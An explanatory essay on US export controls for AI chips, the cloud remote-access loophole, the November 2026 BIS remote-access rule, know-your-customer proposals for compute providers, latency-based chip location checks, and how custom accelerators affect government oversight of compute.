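A chip usually runs twice as fast when its numbers have half as many bits, so multiplying its speed by the number of bits puts different formats on the same scale. If the formats still score differently, the highest score counts. Microsoft's Maia 200 scores about 40,400 in its 4-bit mode and half that in BF16, so its official score would be about 40,400.

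The main threshold is 4,800, and Ironwood exceeds it almost eightfold. The threshold took its present form in October 2023, when the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced a more complicated test with two simplified paragraphs. BIS's newest rule, from November 2026, still uses the same control list entry.

A chip with a lower score also needs a licence if it scores at least 1,600 and has at least 5.92 points per square millimetre of die area. Without this density test, a buyer could get around the main threshold by using a larger number of small, efficient chips. TPU v4, for example, scores 275 × 16 = 4,400, which is below the main threshold. But Google's engineers gave its die area as less than 600 square millimetres, so its density is at least 7.3 and it needs a licence.

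US export rules apply when a chip leaves the United States, moves between other countries or changes hands abroad. They also cover chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because the United States claims authority over advanced chips made anywhere with American technology. They don't cover installing a chip within the United States, so Google doesn't need an export licence to put an Ironwood chip in an Iowa data centre, however powerful the chip is.

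### What the score leaves out

The first version of the test, in October 2022, also measured how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded by making versions of its GPUs for China with slower links and the same arithmetic speed. In October 2023, BIS began scoring chips on arithmetic alone, so that slowing the links no longer got a chip out of the controls.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, exploited a different gap. It scores 2,368, less than a sixth of the H100's score, but its memory supplies 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with the H100's 3,350. Memory bandwidth usually limits decode, so an H20 can generate an answer for a single user about a fifth faster than the much more tightly controlled H100. In April 2025 the American government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20, and a few months later it began to grant licences.

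In January 2026, BIS added memory bandwidth to its written rules, but only to decide which chips qualify for case-by-case review of exports to China. A chip qualifies if it scores less than 21,000 and has a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. (DRAM is the type of memory used in HBM stacks.) Applications to export these chips previously faced a presumption of denial, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's summary, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

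The table applies both limits to several chips. A "yes" means only that BIS would consider an application, and the owner may not want to sell the chip.

| Chip | Score | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Case-by-case review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v5p | 7,344 | 2,765 | Yes |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 10,672 | about 2,900 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Yes |
| Google Ironwood | 36,912 | 7,300 | No |
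| Google TPU 8i | 40,400 | 8,601 | No |
| Google TPU 8t | 50,400 | 6,528 | No |

Under the January rule, a chip must meet a memory bandwidth limit to qualify for lenient treatment. Exceeding that limit doesn't by itself trigger a licence requirement, so another chip like the H20, with fast memory and slow arithmetic, could still fall below the basic threshold. The limit also counts only DRAM bandwidth, which excludes the 80 terabytes per second at which Groq's chip reads its weights from on-chip memory.

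A chip's score is also the same whether the chip works alone or in a pod of 9,216. To address this, BIS began in November 2026 to add up the scores of all the chips a data centre makes available to certain customers.

### Why renting is not exporting

When a customer in Shanghai rents a chip in Singapore, the customer sends it programs and data and receives the results, but the chip stays in Singapore. American law regulated the export of hardware, software and technology, which did not include calculations done for someone else. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which concluded that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reaffirmed this in 2014.

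Chinese companies took advantage of the difference, and neither Tencent nor INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, needed to hide what it was doing. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes how INF Tech used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s.

Whether INF Tech's 2,300 chips were enough to train a new model depends on the model. Tan thinks they were enough to adapt a leading model but "orders of magnitude" too few to train a new one. At the B200's BF16 speed and 40% utilisation, however, they could repeat the training of Llama 3 70B in about five weeks. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take them 18 months, but Tencent's 15,000 chips could finish it in less than three months.

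*U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee in December that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them. That is nearly true for a company that only wants to train a model. However, a compute provider can cut off access to a rented chip, while a government can't recall an exported one. This control is limited, because a customer who has finished training can download the model's weights and keep them.

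### The rule of November 2026

BIS closed much of the gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November. The rule largely keeps the old definition of an export but adds a condition on the chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

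The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined score of 12,000,000, equivalent to 326 Ironwood chips or 1,125 Trainium2s. A full Ironwood pod has 28 times that score, and INF Tech's 2,300 chips would have about seven times it. A customer who stayed just below the threshold and used eight-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation would perform about 4.7 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, or three quarters of what training Llama 3 70B required. At that rate, reaching 10²⁶ operations would take more than five years. The threshold therefore allows much ordinary commercial work and some serious research, but not a leading laboratory's main training run.

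The rule also applies when a data centre changes how it uses its chips. A data centre in Malaysia that buys chips for local customers needs a licence if it later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster says some of BIS's claims about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal are contestable, so the dispute may reach the courts.

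Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion to China. American companies and their subsidiaries are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. Google therefore doesn't need a licence based on destination to send TPUs to its own data centre in Singapore, but it would need a licence if it knew that a Chinese customer would use more than 325 of them there.

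The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States because their chips are not exported. Rogelberg cites an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft that these data centres supply about 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips. ByteDance probably accounts for most of that. The Center expects it to be renting the equivalent of 60,000 top Blackwell chips from American cloud companies by the end of 2026, but this figure is very uncertain, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000. Some of those chips may serve TikTok's American business, in which ByteDance still has a stake, rather than train Chinese models.

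### What Congress has proposed

Tan describes the Remote Access Security Act, which would define remote access as a kind of export and so let BIS regulate rentals inside the United States too. The act would allow BIS to write such rules but not require it to. The table lists the main measures and the latest formal step in each.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | License AI chips worldwide, in tiers of countries | BIS rescinded it in November 2026 without ever enforcing it |
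| Remote-access rule | License chips for foreign data centres with large Chinese customers | In force since 19 November 2026; comments open until 19 January |
| Remote Access Security Act | Treat remote access as an export | The House had passed it by May 2026 |
| Cloud Security Act | Let cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily | Introduced in June 2026 |
| Customer identification rule | Make American cloud companies identify foreign customers | Commerce proposed it in January 2024 |
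| Chip Security Act | Require controlled chips to have location verification | Introduced in May 2025 |

An earlier version of the Remote Access Security Act also passed the House, in 2024, but then stalled in the Senate. The much milder Cloud Security Act would allow cloud companies to report suspicious customers to the Commerce Department but wouldn't require them to (IANS, 2026, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*). Companies dislike reporting paying customers, so a voluntary scheme may produce few reports.

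Tan sets out several arguments made by opponents of tighter rules. A government can threaten to cut off remote access many times but can carry out the threat only once, and doing so early may gain little. China could retaliate by restricting rare earths, as it did in 2025. Foreign data centres might buy Chinese chips to avoid the paperwork, though Chinese manufacturers have few to spare. And American intelligence agencies can learn more about Chinese AI companies that rent from American providers than about those that don't.

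The last argument would be stronger if anyone could show what the agencies have learned. The government could learn much only if the provider looked at its customers' work, which cloud companies generally say they don't do.

### Checking who the customer is

Banks have to verify who their customers are before moving money for them, a practice called know-your-customer (KYC). *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed the same for companies that rent out large amounts of computing power. At the time, American cloud companies had no duty to verify who was using their AI chips.

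The proposed scheme would exempt customers whose computing use falls below a threshold, which the government and industry would set in total operations and revise as training methods improve. Providers would have to verify the identity of customers above the threshold, look for signs of fraud, keep records and report customers who matched a high-risk profile. The Commerce Department would run the scheme and could order a provider to refuse a customer.

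A provider can estimate the operations from its own bills, because it charges by the chip-hour. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 Ironwoods for 30 days:

```
1,000 chips × 30 days × 24 hours      = 720,000 chip-hours
720,000 × 3,600 seconds × 2,307 × 10¹² = 6.0 × 10²⁴ operations at most (BF16)
```

At 40% utilisation the actual count would be about 2.4 × 10²⁴, and with eight-bit arithmetic it could be twice as high. The provider can tell this way whether a customer might be near 10²⁶, though it can't get an exact count.

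Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese cloud customers. They argued that under a ban, American companies would lose business and China would turn to its own chips or other providers. If providers kept these customers, they could see how much computing the customers used and stop them if necessary. Egan and Heim also wanted providers to verify that each customer was a real legal entity, partly so that an AI system couldn't rent computers for itself.

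The November rule comes close to this for data centres abroad. It has a threshold, case-by-case licences and a duty to investigate customers, including their indirect owners. But it measures a data centre's computing capacity, while Egan and Heim would count the operations a customer performs over time. Capacity is easier to check in advance, but a running total would also catch a customer who rented a modest number of chips for years.

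### Four jobs for a compute provider

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, extended the idea from checking customers to enforcing AI rules in general. They compare compute providers to airlines, which keep records of passengers, check their identities and refuse to let some of them board. A provider would have four roles:

| Role | What the provider does | Example |
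|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects its customers' models and data | Stops an intruder from copying a model's weights |
| Record keeper | Keeps summary records of who used how much | Helps investigators trace a harmful model |
| Verifier | Checks identities and some facts about the work | Confirms that a developer reported a large training run |
| Enforcer | Limits or withdraws access | Refuses a customer who lacks a required licence |

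Cloud providers already secure their data centres and keep records for billing. Verifying what customers do and enforcing rules are harder to accept, because providers would be investigating their own customers for the state and might have to punish them.

The enforcer role is particularly awkward with custom accelerators. Google rents TPUs to Anthropic and competes with it, so Anthropic would have reason to worry if Google alone could decide whether Anthropic had broken a rule. A government could reduce this risk by requiring an official order before a provider cuts off a customer and by letting the customer appeal quickly. A model could keep doing damage while the provider waits for an order, so the provider might also need the power to suspend a customer for a few hours in an emergency.

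### How much can a provider see?

Heim and colleagues believe that a provider can usually tell whether a job is large-scale training or serving, and how much computing it has used, without reading the customer's code or data. Training a large model occupies many closely connected chips for weeks, and these chips exchange data in a regular pattern, whereas the computing used for serving rises and falls with the number of users.

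Google also knows the size of the largest machine each TPU customer has, because its optical switches must join cubes of chips into a torus before a large job can start. A GPU cluster's operator knows how many chips it has assigned too, but it may not need to rearrange the network for each job.

Training and serving are getting harder to tell apart, because reinforcement learning involves generating text, which a provider could easily mistake for serving. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that their methods still have to be made robust against customers who try to disguise their work.

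Without access to a developer's code and data, a provider can't learn some of the most important facts about a model, such as what data it was trained on or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. This seriously limits the provider's role as a verifier. It could confirm that a company had trained a very large model, but it couldn't tell a regulator whether the model was dangerous.

The November rule already requires a difficult judgement of this kind. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products, because BIS doesn't consider them a similar threat to national security. A Chinese social media company could rent thousands of chips for recommendations and then use some of them to train a language model. The provider might notice a change in how the chips used memory and networks, but the customer could try to hide this by mixing the two kinds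 of work.

Privacy is the obvious objection to closer monitoring. A customer's code may be its most valuable secret, and a hospital or foreign ministry may have legal reasons to keep its data from an American company. Heim and colleagues reply that providers already hold the billing and technical data needed for the basic checks. That partly answers the objection to record keeping, but a competitor could learn even from a monthly total that a laboratory had started training its next model, so it matters who can read the records.

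Confidential computing, which Google plans to offer with the TPU 8tx, might allow closer checks with less loss of privacy. By itself it makes oversight harder, because it hides a customer's data from the provider too. But the same kind of hardware could sign a statement that a certain program had run on a certain model, and the customer could show the statement to a regulator without revealing the program or the model. According to Heim and colleagues, providers may be able to offer this after further research, so regulators can't count on it yet.

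### Splitting the work and moving it abroad

A customer that wants to avoid a threshold can divide its work among several providers and use a different company name with each. Tan mentions anonymous shell companies, which hide who owns a customer, and virtual private networks, which hide where it connects from. The November rule adds up the chips in linked data centres that operate as one. This covers a provider that splits its own site on paper, but three unrelated providers could each see a small customer and have no reason to suspect that it also uses the others.

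How well a customer can avoid the threshold by splitting work across providers depends on the work. Matching one Ironwood pod while staying below the threshold at each provider would take 29 providers. The customer would also lose the fast links that make a pod behave like one machine, so its chips would sit idle for much of an ordinary training run. Google has trained models across several sites, but it had whole pods at each site and its own network between them. Serving a model is far easier to split, and so is the part of reinforcement learning that only produces attempts.

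Egan and Heim propose that providers cooperate with each other and with the government. A single office that received all the reports could notice that five new companies shared an address, a bank account or a schedule. Competitors may break antitrust law if they exchange information about customers, so Egan and Heim also ask the government to publish guidance on what providers may share. A compute reporting scheme would miss some cases, just as criminals still launder money even though banks have reported suspicious payments for decades. But it would have the advantage of far fewer large customers to examine than banks do.

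Customers can also move to countries with weaker rules, so Heim and colleagues consider international adoption of the scheme essential. For now, American rules can apply wherever the chips go, because almost every advanced accelerator depends on American technology. BIS has also threatened import restrictions and stricter licensing for countries that tolerate evasion. Such threats work best while buyers have no good alternative, and they annoy allies whose cooperation the scheme would need later.

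Tan notes that American auditors had already found BIS stretched by its work on hardware exports alone. Licensing data centres in many countries adds to that work, and a shortage of inspectors could weaken the rule more than attempts at disguise.

### Checking where a chip is

Export licences don't stop smuggling. Rogelberg reports that the Singapore company Megaspeed is suspected of diverting at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. An exporter may have good paperwork and still not know where its chips are a year later, so some members of Congress want the chips to help verify their location.

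The usual method measures how long a chip takes to answer a signed message from a server whose position is known. No signal travels faster than light, about 300,000 kilometres per second, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

```
greatest distance = reply time × speed of light ÷ 2
                  = 0.004 seconds × 300,000 km per second ÷ 2
                  = 600 km
```

If a server in Singapore gets a correct answer from a chip within four milliseconds, the chip can't be in Shenzhen. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can add a delay to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its answer. Someone who extracted the key could leave a small computer in Singapore to answer the messages while the chip worked elsewhere.

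Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software for locating chips. Morrison Foerster's list of the November rule's main changes doesn't include a requirement for location checks. Such checks wouldn't prevent remote access, since a customer in another country can use a chip that is where its licence requires it to be.

A location check adds little for an accelerator that never leaves its designer's data centres. Google, for example, already knows where the TPUs it keeps are. The check would become useful once Google sold them, and Google could design it into both the chip and the software the buyer needs.

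### Do custom accelerators make oversight easier?

The argument that custom chips give governments control starts from the small number of companies that own them. Nvidia's chips pass through server manufacturers, distributors and small cloud companies in many countries, and chips can disappear at any of these points. Until 2026, Google's TPUs stayed in Google's own buildings, so a government that wanted to count them could ask one company and check its answer against the size and power supply of its data centres.

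Custom accelerators are also unattractive to smugglers. A stolen GPU server works with software that anyone can download and many buyers know how to use, but a stolen TPU needs matching boards, links and optical switches, along with support from Google that a thief won't get. A determined thief could probably run a few TPUs, but would struggle to build a large cluster or find customers for it.

A regulator can also check a company's count of its chips against its suppliers' records. Suppose TSMC had delivered 500,000 accelerators to a company that reported 400,000 in use. The other 100,000 would have to be in storage, scrapped, sold or missing, and the regulator could ask the company which. The same check works for chips that are never sold, as long as TSMC makes them.

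American rules already control chips through the foundries that make them. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires foundries to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre accelerators unless the designer is approved or there is other evidence to the contrary. The rule came after Huawei obtained huge numbers of dies from TSMC through intermediaries. In November 2026, BIS gave designers in countries that need a licence for such chips fewer ways to overcome the presumption. A Chinese company can therefore no longer count on getting a custom accelerator made in Taiwan by describing it as another kind of chip.

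Most of these controls depend on a transaction, which limits their reach. When Google trains Gemini on its own TPUs in the United States, it exports nothing and has no customer, so neither the export rules nor a duty to check customers applies. The reporting rules in the 2023 executive order did cover companies that train models on their own chips, but those rules are no longer in force.

A compute provider may also be the AI developer. Heim and colleagues note that the most advanced AI work happens at the hyperscalers or with their close partners. Their proposal would treat a provider's use of its own compute like any other customer's, so that a company couldn't escape the rules by failing to list itself as a customer. Egan and Heim suggested something similar in 2023 but left the details to further research.

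Formally recording internal use would improve the records, but the company would still be overseeing itself. A cloud division that found a problem with its own research division would have to report its employer, and the same executives would decide whether to shut down their most important project. A bank may check its customers honestly and still need an outside auditor for its own accounts. Similarly, a regulator would need its own access to the usage records of Google, Meta or OpenAI, and the right to inspect the machines and compare them with what the foundry delivered.

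This problem also arises with GPUs that a company owns and controls, such as the Nvidia chips on which Meta trains its most advanced models. Custom chips make it worse in one respect, because a GPU seller at least knows how many chips the company bought and what they can do. A company that designs its own chips may not publish how many it has or their full specifications. It would still have to give BIS the specifications before exporting the chips, but not if it used them all domestically.

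With more chip designers, governments also have to deal with more companies. When Nvidia sold nearly all the chips that mattered, a government could cover most of the market by asking it for a location check or a list of customers. Now the government also has to ask Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, and each would have to build location checks into different hardware. Five more companies is manageable. All five use TSMC, so control over manufacturing is hardly weaker than before. It would weaken if many moved to Samsung or Intel, although Intel is American and Samsung is based in South Korea, an American ally.

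### When TPUs leave Google's buildings

Selling the chips to outside customers removes part of the advantage, because a government then has more owners to ask. If Google or Amazon sells complete systems to other countries, those systems will need export licences, as Nvidia's do, and some may be resold or rented to people who couldn't have bought them.

Renting chips through a reseller can limit what the chip supplier learns about an AI developer. If Anthropic rented Google's TPUs from Oracle, Oracle could keep the usage records, and Google would know only what it had supplied. No company would have to oversee its own training run, and Google, Anthropic's closest competitor, would learn less about Anthropic's plans. But Oracle would have a reason to be lenient with large customers, because it would still depend on them for income.

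Four companies would each hold a different part of the information a regulator needed. TSMC would know how many chips it had made, Google would know where it had delivered them, Oracle would know who was renting them and for how long, and Anthropic would know what it had trained. No American rule yet requires anyone to combine this information for a data centre in the United States.
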